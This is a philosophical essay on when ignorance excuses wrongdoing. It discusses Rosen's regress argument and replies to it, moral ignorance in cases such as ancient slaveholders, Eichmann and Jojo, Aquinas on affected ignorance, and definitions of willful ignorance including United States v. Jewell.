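1. The surgeon does not know that she is ordering the wrong blood. So she is to blame for harming the patient only if she is to blame for not knowing his blood type.
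2. People can't decide what to believe in the way they can decide to raise an arm. So if she is to blame for her mistake, it must be because of something she did or failed to do earlier. In this case, she failed to check the chart.
3. The same principle applies to that failure. If she knew at the time that she ought to check and didn't bother, she is to blame. But suppose it slipped her mind. Then she is to blame for not checking only if she is to blame for forgetting.
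4. She didn't choose to forget either, so we have to look for a still earlier failure. If she is a forgetful person, perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she knew this and kept quiet out of embarrassment, she is to blame for everything that followed. If that also slipped her mind, we have to look further back.
5. If we never reach a moment at which she knowingly did wrong, she is not to blame for any of it.

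Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what one ought to do. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". He and Zimmerman count an act as akratic only if the person consciously believes, while acting, that it is wrong, all things considered. A belief he holds but isn't thinking about at the time is not enough.

The argument therefore excuses far more people than absent-minded surgeons. Rosen applies it to anyone who knows an act is morally wrong but thinks something else matters more. He imagines a woman who steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She admits she had no right to it, but she was in a hurry and didn't think their interests counted for much. On Rosen's view, she doesn't know how much those interests count. The careerist is in the same position if he thinks his promotion is worth a thousand lives.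 He would then be to blame only if he had at some point knowingly neglected to think about what matters.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* applies the principle to the policemen of the battalion Browning studied. If they did not know that it was wrong to shoot the women and children of Józefów, they are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing. Eichmann as Arendt describes him would also be blameless, unless he once consciously refused to think when he knew that he should. He claimed to have knowingly stopped living by Kant's principle, which might have been such a moment, but Stangneth considers the claim a lie. If it is, his guilt for hundreds of thousands of deaths might depend on whether he briefly judged, as he drove away from the pit at Minsk, that he ought to have no more to do with the killing. It is hard to believe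 that his guilt depends on one passing thought.

Zimmerman and Levy think such moments are rare and that people are rarely to blame. Rosen argues that we can never be confident of having found one, because people who seem to act against their better judgment may have talked themselves out of that judgment first. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick, 2008) mentions Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem right because the people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries.

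FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to detect akrasia. He says he often eats a heaping bowl of ice cream knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't. People sometimes feel guilty as they act, hide what they are doing or admit later that they knew better. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Poehlman hid his fraud and could still have thought it justified, but we accept similar evidence about other states of mind. This answers Rosen's doubts, but it doesn't help with people who never knowingly did what they thought they shouldn't, and they probably include most thoughtless wrongdoers. To blame them, we have to reject one of the argument's other steps.

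### Knowing without thinking about it

The mildest reply is that blame requires awareness, but the awareness needn't be conscious. Zimmerman argues that a belief can't play any part in someone's reasons for acting unless he is thinking about it, but Rik Peels and others disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who goes to the park because she needs a break, and who also believes that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there. These beliefs can be among her reasons even if she isn't thinking about them.

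Another good argument for this reply is that if only conscious beliefs counted, a wrongdoer could escape blame by never thinking about whether he was doing wrong. Arendt's Eichmann did something close to this, and it would be perverse to hold him blameless because of the very habit that made him dangerous.

Levy answers that we can expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and that people can't reason from a belief they don't know they have. This standard seems too strict. Experienced drivers stop at a red light without reasoning about it, and we reasonably expect them to do so.

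If dormant beliefs count, the surgeon is to blame. She believes that doctors should check charts, even if she doesn't think of it that morning, so we don't have to trace her blame to anything earlier than her failure to check the chart. The incurious official is a harder case. He has no dormant belief that the passengers will die, because he has never put the facts together. But he probably believes that an official ought to read what he initials. If so, he is to blame for not reading his papers properly, and therefore for his ignorance. Whether he is also to blame for the deaths depends on how much he had to foresee. He could easily have foreseen that he would miss something important, but Zimmerman would say he is to blame for the deaths only if he actually foresaw it.

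Guerrero instead rejects the principle the argument starts from. He distinguishes three ways of being ignorant of a fact. A person may never have thought about it, may have a false belief about it, or may have thought about it without knowing what to believe. Someone who is unsure whether a killing is wrong and goes ahead is taking a chance, so he can be to blame even if his uncertainty is not his fault. Guerrero sums this up in his title, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", and uses it to argue against killing and eating certain animals. His rule clearly covers the avoider, who suspects the truth and signs, but it doesn't cover the incurious official, who has no doubts.

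One of Guerrero's examples is closer to the incurious official. A dogsitter has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines that can't feel pain. He regularly pushes a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to save himself a slightly longer walk, and the dog seems to be in agony. Magazines on his coffee table explain in detail that dogs feel pain, and he has thought of checking but hasn't bothered. Guerrero thinks the dogsitter is obviously to blame for his ignorance. Few people would excuse him even if he had never thought of checking, since the dog's behaviour should have made him wonder, just as the papers should have made the official wonder.

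Philip Robichaud loosens the requirement in another way in *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia*. He argues that someone can rationally look into a matter without believing that he must, as long as he sees good enough reasons to. Levy replied in *Culpable ignorance* (2016), defending his view that we can reasonably expect people to look only when they judge that they ought to. Robichaud seems right about ordinary life, where people often look things up because it seems worthwhile, without first concluding that they have a duty to. But Robichaud's argument applies to the incurious official only if he saw some reason to look, and perhaps he saw none.

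### Mr Potter's vices

Other philosophers don't require awareness when they judge how someone became ignorant. James Montmarquet argues that people have direct, though incomplete, control over their beliefs, because they can control how carefully they form them. When someone whistles carefully, they control both the care and the whistling, and Montmarquet thinks belief is similar. Zimmerman objects that whistling is an action, while a belief is a state that may or may not result from taking care. Zimmerman seems right, since a careful person can still form a false belief.

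FitzPatrick doesn't need Montmarquet's claim, because he blames people for what they do or fail to do about their beliefs. His main example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter ruins poor families and thinks he is being no more aggressive than business allows. In FitzPatrick's version, Potter learned as a boy that his equally ruthless father's ways were good enough. He has since had a good education, heard plenty of criticism and lived for years in the same town as the decent George Bailey, but he dismisses every challenge as socialist or naive. He may never have refused to listen while knowing that he ought to.

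FitzPatrick thinks Potter is nevertheless to blame for his ignorance. He argues that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given his abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so through akrasia or by exercising vices such as arrogance, laziness, dogmatism and incuriosity. He doesn't think we have to trace each of these failings to an earlier act. He admits, half joking, that he first became convinced Rosen was wrong because Rosen's view would excuse the worst politicians too easily.

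Levy denies that we can reasonably expect better of Potter. He grants that Potter has these vices but says Potter doesn't see them as vices. From Potter's point of view the criticisms are irrelevant, so he has no reason to take them seriously and would do so only by luck.

FitzPatrick's description of Potter contains a good answer to this. When studying the stock market, Potter would never rely on a single firm of analysts with a vested interest. He knows that people should test their opinions against opposing arguments, but he doesn't test his own opinions about how to treat people. So he has a reason to listen that he himself would recognise. FitzPatrick agrees that if Potter had no idea that opinions need testing, we would have to look further into his past. He also accepts that indoctrination, the limits of a culture or the sheer difficulty of a question can excuse people, and he admits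 he has no clear rule for where the excuses end.

FitzPatrick's test covers the incurious official, who was able to read his papers and had every opportunity to do so. Unlike Potter, he doesn't need to change his outlook, because he already thinks that killing civilians is murder. But the test also requires a vice. FitzPatrick's list of vices includes incuriosity, which seems to describe a man who initials such papers day after day without asking a question. If grief or exhaustion had kept him from taking them in, FitzPatrick would have much less reason to blame him.

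### The unused capacity to notice

Some people seem to deserve blame even though they have no relevant vice and never knowingly neglected anything. George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school, which usually takes a few minutes. This time she spends several hours sorting out a dispute about her children's behaviour. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious from the heat. She loves the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes was not wrong.

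Sher thinks Alessandra is to blame because she should and could have remembered. Rudy defends a similar view by changing the definition of control. Zimmerman and Rosen assume that people directly control only what they do intentionally and knowingly. Rudy says a person directly controls something if she has the abilities needed to bring it about and a fair opportunity to use them. On this definition, people can directly control whether they remember or notice something, though neither is an intentional action, so they can have a duty to remember and not just to take precautions against forgetting.

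Rudy's own example is Jill, who is baking for a small children's party. A father tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill turns to other tasks, forgets and puts nuts in the cake, and the girl goes into anaphylactic shock. Jill could have asked her husband to text her a reminder every ten minutes, but no reasonable person would demand that for one simple fact. So she did not wrongly neglect any earlier precaution. Rudy blames her for the forgetting itself, because she was able to remember and nothing prevented her from doing so.

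He presumes that normal adults have the relevant abilities unless there is evidence that they don't. A neurological disease would be evidence that the surgeon lacked them, and so would a record of nearly always forgetting charts, unless she forgot them because she didn't care about her work. She might also have had the abilities but no fair opportunity to use them, for instance if she was on her third twelve-hour shift in a row.

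Rudy concedes that he has no conclusive argument against Zimmerman's idea of control. Levy objects that whether a memory comes to mind at the right moment is a matter of chance, and that we can't reasonably expect people to be lucky. An unused ability is also hard to define. Sher says that Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have done so in an appropriate range of similar situations. She would almost always remember it on quiet afternoons, but she might almost always forget it in the middle of a long quarrel at the school. The verdict on her depends on which situations we choose, and Sher doesn't explain how to choose them.

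Philosophers also disagree about whether our reactions to such cases are reliable. Levy and Matthew Talbert suggest that when something terrible happens, people wrongly infer that the forgetful person didn't care. Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people's judgments depended mainly on whether the forgetful person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much she seemed to care. This supports Sher's and Rudy's views as descriptions of how people assign blame, but it doesn't show that people are right to assign it that way. Levy's objection still has force for a single lapse like Jill's.

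It has much less force against the incurious official. Forgetting a phone call once may be bad luck, but he overlooked the same pattern in paper after paper, with time to think between them. We can also find out whether he was able to notice it. If he would notice at once that a shipment of coal had gone to a depot with no room for it, he could have noticed that people were going to a camp with no beds or food. If he never notices anything in any paper, he may be incapable of the work, or he may never have cared enough to try. Rudy would excuse him only if he were incapable.

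### How much blame for negligence?

Rudy's and Sher's replies apply most directly to the incurious official, since they require neither suspicion nor a vice. FitzPatrick's applies if a vice such as incuriosity explains his failure, and Peels's applies if he believed, without thinking about it, that he ought to read his papers. His negligence is therefore easier to blame than Jill's. Other philosophers, who judge people by whether their acts show proper concern for others, would ask whether his failure to notice shows that the passengers didn't matter to him.

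But none of this makes him as guilty as the careerist. Rudy accepts that people who do wrong unwittingly are less to blame than if they had known. This matters because, if blame depended only on what people were able to know, the two men would be equally guilty. Both had the intelligence and the opportunity to understand what the trains were for.

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, raises a related objection to David Brink, who bases responsibility on people's capacities and their fair opportunity to use them. Husak offers three cases in which he thinks Brink can't explain why it matters whether a wrongdoer knew he was doing wrong. Someone who bases responsibility on capacities could adopt Rudy's view that capacities determine whether a person is to blame at all, and actual knowledge determines how much. This answer is sensible, but it means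 capacities are only part of what makes people blameworthy.

Fair opportunity also limits what we can demand of officials. If the incurious official's ministry had sent him two thousand papers a day and kept the figures for beds, food and returning trains in three different files, he might have had no real chance to connect them. He would then have a much better excuse, and we would have to ask who had arranged his work that way, and why.

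## Can someone be innocently ignorant that an atrocity is wrong?

The believer knew what would happen to the passengers, so his only possible excuse is that he sincerely thought the killing was right. Many people would say that this belief makes him worse, but some philosophers argue that a blameless moral mistake excuses a person for the same reason that a blameless factual mistake excuses the deceived official.

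### No one does wrong willingly

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates claims that no one does wrong willingly. He argues in the *Meno* that nobody wants what he knows to be bad for him, and in the *Gorgias* that doing wrong is the worst thing that can happen to a person, because it damages his soul. Anyone who does wrong must therefore have mistaken something bad for something good. If Socrates is right, all evil is a kind of ignorance, and nobody acts against his better judgment.

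Socrates sometimes reasons as if it follows from this that nobody is ever to blame. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the accuser at his trial that a man who corrupts the young unintentionally needs instruction, not punishment. But in the *Gorgias* he says that a wrongdoer should hurry to the judge as a sick man hurries to the doctor, since punishment cures the soul. There he treats the wrongdoer's ignorance as a disorder of the soul rather than a lack of information.

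The Socratic claim does not excuse anyone by itself, because not knowing what is worth having is different from not knowing what one is doing. On Socrates' account, the careerist thinks that a promotion will benefit him more than helping to kill a thousand people will harm him, and we blame him for that mistake. The deceived official, by contrast, does not know that anyone will die. The Socratic claim also applies equally to the hater, the careerist and the believer, so it gives us no reason to excuse the believer in particular. To excuse him, we would need an argument that moral ignorance excuses people in the same way as factual ignorance.

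### The ancient slaveholder

In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) takes the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant, and extends it from factual to moral ignorance. His main example is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, in one version a Sumerian lord who buys and sells debtors and prisoners of war, makes them work without pay and separates families when it suits him.

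Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* why ancient slavery suits Rosen's purpose. Anyone might lose a battle and become a slave, so ancient slavery did not depend on a belief that some races were inferior. A slaveholder could therefore know every relevant fact about his slaves, including how much they suffered, and still think it permissible to own them.

Rosen has no doubt that the lord acted wrongly. But everyone the lord knew accepted slavery, and he may have thought about right and wrong as carefully as anyone could reasonably demand. Rosen thinks he would have had to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong. On Rosen's view, we can regret the injustice, but we shouldn't resent the lord for it. Rosen contrasts him with Thomas Jefferson, who kept slaves when the case against slavery was well known.

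Rosen extends the excuse to an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. When his daughters later reproach him, he should apologise and try to make amends. Rosen thinks the father also has a good defence, because he would have had to invent a new moral outlook to act differently, but that it would be unseemly for him to use it.

### What the slaveholder knows

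Harman denies that cases of factual ignorance support Rosen. She imagines Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing that it is sugar. Everyone agrees that Anne is not to blame, but the case fits two different principles:

1. Someone who is ignorant of every fact that makes her act wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for that ignorance.
2. Someone who is ignorant that her act is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for that ignorance.

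Anne's case supports the first principle, but Rosen needs the second. The first does not excuse the slaveholder, because he knows that he is holding people by force and making them work. Only someone who already thinks that moral ignorance is an excuse has any reason to accept the second.

This is a good objection to Rosen's argument, but it does not explain why the slaveholder is to blame. To explain that, Harman draws on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who thinks people are to blame for what they do when it comes from caring too little about what matters morally. A person can care about something that matters morally, such as other people's pain, without thinking of it as moral or ever using the word "wrong". Philosophers call this a "quality of will" view because it bases moral judgments of people on the concern or indifference that their acts express.

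Harman adds that people can show indifference in what they believe. Thinking that slavery is acceptable, while knowing what it does to slaves, is itself a way of caring too little about them. On her view, the slaveholder is to blame for the belief and, independently, for the act. This avoids the regress argument, since she doesn't have to find an earlier moment at which he knowingly did wrong.

Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, defend a similar view with the example of a man who extorts money from vulnerable people. They find it strange that he should be to blame only if he regards extortion as immoral. That would make respect for morality's authority more important than the people morality is supposed to protect.

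In *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, Talbert (2013) considers the question from the victim's side, using Rosen's example of Bill, who lies to his wife because a bad upbringing taught him that his own convenience can matter more than morality. Rosen thinks that if Bill is not at fault for believing this, his wife can only pity him. Talbert replies that the lie expresses Bill's judgment that he may overlook her interests when they get in his way, and that she can reasonably resent that judgment, however he came by it. He argues that victims who are asked to see nothing objectionable in such treatment are being asked to concede that their own welfare doesn't matter.

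Levy thinks it is unfair to blame people who could not have reasoned their way to a better decision from what they already believed. Talbert accepts that we can't reasonably expect such people to act better, but he denies that blame depends on this. He thinks blame is partly a protest against how someone treated other people, and that this protest can be justified even if the wrongdoer could never have been persuaded.

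Talbert's answer works well for resentment but less well for punishment. The families of the people on the train have every reason to resent the believer without first examining how he was educated. But a court that hangs a man does more than protest, and because his life is at stake, Levy's question about fairness is harder to dismiss.

Harman must also accept the uncomfortable consequence that the slaveholder is to blame for his belief even if his evidence justified it. She calls this a kind of moral bad luck. She doubts that such beliefs are justified, because she thinks people who know the facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. She admits that she does not defend this claim. It is far more plausible for mass murder than for a hard question in business ethics.

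### Huckleberry Finn

The quality of will view also explains how someone can deserve praise for doing what he thinks is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy from slave-owning Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave. Huck's conscience tells him that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, but he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and he decides not to bother about right and wrong any more.

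Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's decision to help Jim as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) sides with Bennett. Arpaly argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a friend and a human being, and responds to exactly what makes helping him right, even though he doesn't know that it is right.

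Some philosophers think blame depends on whether a person believes he is doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this view someone can deserve blame even for a right act. Huck Finn, who believes he is doing wrong by protecting Jim, would then be to blame, and few readers of the novel would agree.

Huck's case shows that someone can deserve praise without knowing that he is doing right. Blame might follow different rules, so the case doesn't prove that the believer is guilty. But it would be odd to judge the believer only by his opinion of his own conduct if we judge Huck by what he cares about instead.

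Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, whose bad morality overrode his sympathy. In October 1943 Himmler told a meeting of SS generals at Posen that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. He was proud that they had endured this and, in his opinion, remained decent. He saw pity as a weakness to overcome for the sake of duty, much as Huck sees his loyalty to Jim. On Arpaly's view, someone who believes in a bad morality but feels some pity is still to blame if he gives his victims' lives far too little weight in deciding what to do.

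A Nazi has a better defence if he claims to have been mistaken about the facts. Harman accepts that a false moral belief can be innocent if it results from an innocent factual mistake. Many Nazis said that Jews were waging a secret war to destroy Germany, and people may kill in self-defence. But there was no such war, and anyone who believed in it had to ignore the Jewish neighbours and war veterans he had known all his life. Even a real war would not have justified killing babies. Himmler said in a second speech at Posen that he had no right to let the children grow up to take revenge. Anyone willing to kill children for what they might do one day is making a moral mistake as well as a factual one.

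### Jojo and the psychopath

Susan Wolf's example of Jojo is harder for the quality of will view. Jojo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. As a boy, he spends his days with his father and grows up to admire him. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

Wolf uses Jojo to argue against philosophers who hold people responsible for any action that comes from values they endorse, which she calls their deep selves. Jojo endorses everything he does, but she doubts that he is responsible, because nobody with his childhood could have turned out much better. She therefore adds the requirement that the deep self be sane, meaning able to tell right from wrong. She adapts this requirement from the M'Naghten rules, the English legal test of insanity, and applies it to Nazis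 and slaveholders. She thinks they were not fully responsible if their societies left them with mistaken values that they could not help having.

In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested whether people share Wolf's reaction. They gave each student one of three versions of the story, thirty students per version, and asked them to rate Jojo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7.

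| Version | Average blame |
|---|---|
| A cruel dictator, with nothing said about his childhood | 5.8 |
| Raised by his father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| Raised the same way, then spends a year abroad at 21 and sees rulers who respect their subjects | 4.93 |

The students blamed Jojo less when they knew about his upbringing, but none of those who read the second version thought he was entirely blameless. The year abroad made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. Wolf's argument relies on our intuitions about Jojo, so it matters that most people don't seem to share hers, though a small survey of students can't establish who deserves blame. Faraci and Shoemaker also object that she shows only that Jojo doesn't know torture is wrong, not that he can't know it.

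Talbert and Arpaly would blame Jojo because he cares nothing for the people he tortures. A distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson may explain why other people hesitate. Watson separates judging that an act reveals a fault in someone from holding that person to a demand and treating him as answerable for failing to meet it. Jojo is certainly cruel, but it is more doubtful that we can fairly hold him to a demand he never had a real chance to understand.

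The believer doesn't have Jojo's excuse unless he had a childhood like Jojo's. The other five officials have ordinary moral opinions, and if the believer grew up among people like them, he had plenty of chances to learn that killing civilians is murder.

Psychopaths raise a different problem, because they may know the rules but lack guilt, remorse and concern for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether such people know their acts are wrong. Motivational internalists think anyone who believes an act is wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. On their view, a psychopath who feels none knows only that other people disapprove. Externalists think moral knowledge depends on intellect, which psychopaths don't lack.

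Psychologists have tested what psychopaths understand about morality. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic patients in secure hospitals did not separate moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later asked prisoners to sort a list of acts into these two groups, after telling them how many belonged in each. Prisoners with high overall scores for psychopathy did about as well as the others. However, they may have been reporting what society thinks is wrong, which internalists say is all that psychopaths know about morality.

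On a simple quality of will view, the psychopath is blameworthy because indifference to other people is his defining trait. But if he can't grasp why anyone's suffering should matter, his indifference may be closer to an animal's than to contempt. Talbert himself says that a wild animal that injures someone does not express a judgment that its victim is unimportant. Psychopaths form far richer judgments about people than animals do, so their indifference probably falls somewhere between an animal's and contempt. Eichmann, by contrast, cared a great deal about duty by his own account, and on Arendt's account he took his idea of it from the wrong people.

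### Did whole societies choose not to know?

Michele Moody-Adams thinks philosophers excuse whole societies too easily. Hardly anyone in ancient Greece questioned slavery, but this doesn't show that the Greeks were unable to. *Willful Ignorance* (Wieland, 2016) recounts her argument that anyone who can speak can negate a statement, and so can imagine a society organised differently, an ability that a culture can't take away. Slaveholders benefited from slavery and had good reason not to look at it closely, so their ignorance was often "affected", her term for choosing not to know what one can and should know.

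One of Moody-Adams's examples is a torturer who calls his method "the parrot's swing", a name that keeps him from seeing it as torture. Another is a mother who never asks how her son can afford the expensive presents he gives her. Moody-Adams thinks that people who blame the culture overlook how easily ordinary, decent people do terrible things, which she calls the banality of wrongdoing.

Levy replies that being able to imagine a world without slavery is no reason to take the idea seriously. People can also imagine a world without money, and few conclude that money is wrong. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, adds that Aristotle had every incentive not to examine slavery but did so anyway, and still concluded that some people were slaves by nature. Slavery itself hid much of the evidence against it, and as an aristocrat Aristotle rarely dealt with slaves in ways that would have shown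 him what they were capable of.

Benson's best example is a slave who accepts slavery. He was raised to think of himself as part of another man's equipment, and everyone around him treats slavery as a fact of nature. Like Aristotle, he has reasons not to question it, since questioning it would gain him little in practice. But Benson doubts that the slave chose his ignorance, because someone with his upbringing could hardly see slavery as an institution people might discuss and decide about. Benson argues that even if the slave could in principle have seen that slavery was wrong, nobody could fairly have expected him to.

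Benson argues only that culture excuses some people for some wrongs, and he agrees with Moody-Adams that people use this excuse too often. He seems right on both points. Her argument from imagination proves too little, but her account of motive fits people who profit from a practice and hear others object to it. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* similarly argues that even widespread moral ignorance can be blameworthy when it comes from vice.

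Nazi Germany fits Moody-Adams's account much better than ancient Greece does. Arendt describes "language rules" under which officials wrote "evacuation" or "special treatment" when they meant deportation or killing. She thought these terms kept the officials from connecting their work with what they had always known about murder. Secrecy also had practical uses, such as keeping victims calm, so the code words don't prove a bad conscience. But Himmler complained at Posen that all eighty million Germans approved of getting rid of the Jews, yet each came to him with one decent Jew to spare. If he was even partly right, many people who accepted the policy could still see that it was wrong when it threatened someone they knew.

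### Eichmann and Sergeant Schmid

Arendt thought that Eichmann's circumstances made it "well-nigh impossible" for him to know that he was doing wrong. If that is true, Rosen would probably have to excuse him. But unlike the Sumerian lord, Eichmann had grown up in a society that regarded murder as a crime, and he was twenty-six when Hitler came to power. To see that the deportations were wrong, he only had to remember what he had learned as a child. If Arendt was right about the transport he diverted to Lodz, he still remembered it in the autumn of 1941.

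For Harman, Arpaly and Talbert, it doesn't matter much whether Eichmann could have known he was doing wrong. He knew he was sending people to their deaths, and in the telephone call about Bordeaux he worried about his prestige. This view supports Arendt's conclusion better than her own remarks about "intent to do wrong" do, because it explains how someone can be guilty without knowing his act is wrong.

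Zinn (2016), in *Culpability for Moral Ignorance and Reasonable Moral Expectations*, proposes a middle position. She thinks we can sometimes reasonably expect a person to avoid an act even if we couldn't have expected him to avoid the false belief behind it. Even a man who is sure of his duty may have other warnings that he should hold back. Eichmann told the police how much the shootings had horrified him. A feeling like that made Huck change his mind, and it could have made Eichmann doubt his duty even while everyone around him approved.

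Some people in the same war did recognise the crime. At Eichmann's trial Abba Kovner, who had led Jewish resistance fighters in Vilna, told the court about Anton Schmid, an Austrian sergeant in the German army. Schmid ran an office in Vilna for soldiers who had lost their units. He gave Jews forged papers and drove them out of the city in army trucks, without taking any money. The army executed him in the spring of 1942. Arendt wrote that everything would have been utterly different if there had been more such stories to tell.

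One brave man doesn't prove that everyone could have seen what he saw, and Rosen might reply that Schmid was a moral genius, which nobody has a duty to be. But Schmid had run a small radio shop in Vienna and had no new moral theory. In his last letters to his wife, he described the mass shootings, blamed his soft heart, and said he had helped without thinking about it much. This fits poorly with Arendt's expectation that thinking would protect people from evil. Schmid was more like Huck in this respect, though he had no bad conscience to overcome.

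Schmid was exceptional for his courage. Arendt also discusses Peter Bamm, a German army doctor who wrote after the war that he and his comrades had known an SS unit was killing the Jews of Sevastopol in gas vans. They did nothing, he said, because anyone who protested would have disappeared within a day. He may have been making excuses, but he did not claim to have thought the killing was right. Eichmann would have needed far less courage than Schmid, since he could have asked for other duties. He needed no more insight than Bamm to see that the killing was wrong, and he had watched one of the shootings at Minsk.

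## What makes ignorance willful rather than genuine?

Neither the incurious official nor the avoider knows that the passengers will die. The incurious official never wondered what his papers meant, but the avoider did wonder, and told his secretary to file the camp's reports unread so that he would not find out. Most people see the difference at once, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to define it. They dispute how strongly the person must suspect the truth, what he must do to avoid it, and whether his reason for avoiding it matters.

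### Aquinas on not wanting to know

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas took up Aristotle's question of when ignorance makes an act involuntary. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness*, he answers that it depends on how the ignorance relates to the person's will.

Antecedent ignorance comes before the will and misleads it. An archer takes proper precautions, shoots an arrow, and kills a passerby he didn't know was there. He had no duty to know, and he would not have shot if he had known. Aquinas calls such an act involuntary, and the deceived official's signature is another example.

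Concomitant ignorance accompanies an act without causing it. Suppose a hunter who wants his enemy dead shoots him, mistaking him for a stag, but would have shot him even if he had recognized him. Aquinas follows Aristotle in calling this killing "non-voluntary", because the hunter can't will what he doesn't know he is doing, but the killing isn't against his will either.

Consequent ignorance results from the will. In the clearest case, which Aquinas calls "affected ignorance", someone wishes not to know, either to have an excuse for his sin or to keep anything from holding him back. Aquinas also includes people who don't try to learn what they ought to know, and people whom passion or habit keeps from considering it. He counts their ignorance as voluntary because they could and should have corrected it.

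Aquinas therefore classes both the avoider's ignorance and the incurious official's as consequent, but only the avoider's is affected. He also grants that consequent ignorance makes an act involuntary "in a certain respect" if the person would not have acted had he known. This fits the avoider well, because he keeps away from the reports out of doubt that he could go on signing after reading them, whereas the hunter would have shot anyway.

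### Building the definition

Kevin Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, gives a more exact definition, which draws on work by the legal philosopher Douglas Husak. Slightly simplified, a person is willfully ignorant of a truth if he meets four conditions:

1. He does not know or believe it.
2. He suspects it, and has good reason to.
3. He could find out without unreasonable effort, and he is aware of this.
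4. He avoids finding out because he does not want to know.

Lynch's everyday example is Burke, who develops symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and usually fatal disease. Burke has the disease. He avoids the doctor because he would rather not know.

Suppose the avoider had read one report describing the killing before he told his secretary to file the rest. He would know what happened at the camp, and his precautions would only help him pretend otherwise. Husak thinks a willfully ignorant person can have evidence strong enough for knowledge, but Lynch replies that nobody can both know something and be ignorant of it. Lynch also doesn't count people as willfully ignorant if they believe the truth on evidence too weak for knowledge, since it would be odd to call them ignorant of what they correctly believe.

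The incurious official fails the second condition because he suspects nothing. The deceived official fails it too, because he came home from the model village sure that the passengers would live, and so had no question to avoid. The suspicion also has to be reasonable. In another version of the story, Burke is a hypochondriac with no symptoms who fears he has the disease because a fortune-teller warned him about his health. He happens to have it, but nobody would expect him to see a doctor because of that warning, and Lynch doubts that he is willfully ignorant.

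The third condition excludes people for whom learning the truth would be too great a burden. If the test for the disease would cost Burke all his savings, we would not accuse him of willful ignorance for skipping it. In a subtler case from Lynch, Farrell is buying a toothbrush when it occurs to him that the manufacturer may be wicked. He could look it up in minutes, but if he has to investigate this toothbrush, he has to investigate everything else he buys, and that may be too much to ask. The avoider doesn't have this excuse, because he has a particular reason to worry about one camp and could settle the matter with one telephone call.

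If Burke is so depressed that he doesn't care whether he is dying, he doesn't meet the fourth condition. He stays at home, but he isn't avoiding the doctor, and he would go if his wife insisted. Husak says that laziness, stupidity or lack of curiosity is not enough to make ignorance willful. Someone who meant to look into a suspicion and forgot is negligent.

Lynch adds the condition that the person should, or at least arguably should, know the truth. He imagines a man whose daughter was murdered by a sadist and who stays away from court on the day the lawyers describe what she suffered. The man suspects dreadful things and deliberately avoids learning them, though he easily could, yet it seems wrong to call him willfully ignorant. Lynch thinks the word "willful" implies that the person should know, since people speak of willful cruelty but never of willful kindness. He applies the condition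 loosely enough to include even Burke, who may be entitled to stay away from the doctor. The avoider also meets it, because a man who sends a thousand people somewhere ought to know what will happen to them there.

### A car from Tijuana

Criminal courts needed a definition of willful ignorance long before philosophers offered one, because many statutes punish only people who act "knowingly". In the leading American case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered $100 to drive a car across the border to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space he couldn't explain, and drove off. According to Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch’s Criminally Ignorant*, Jewell figured that if he hadn't found anything,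 the authorities wouldn't either. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a compartment behind the rear seat.

The trial judge told the jury that they could convict Jewell even if he was not aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him, and nine of the thirteen judges who heard his appeal upheld the verdict. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Judge James Browning argued for the majority that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. He also warned that if only positive knowledge counted, drug couriers would deliberately avoid it. His claim that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge has been much more controversial.

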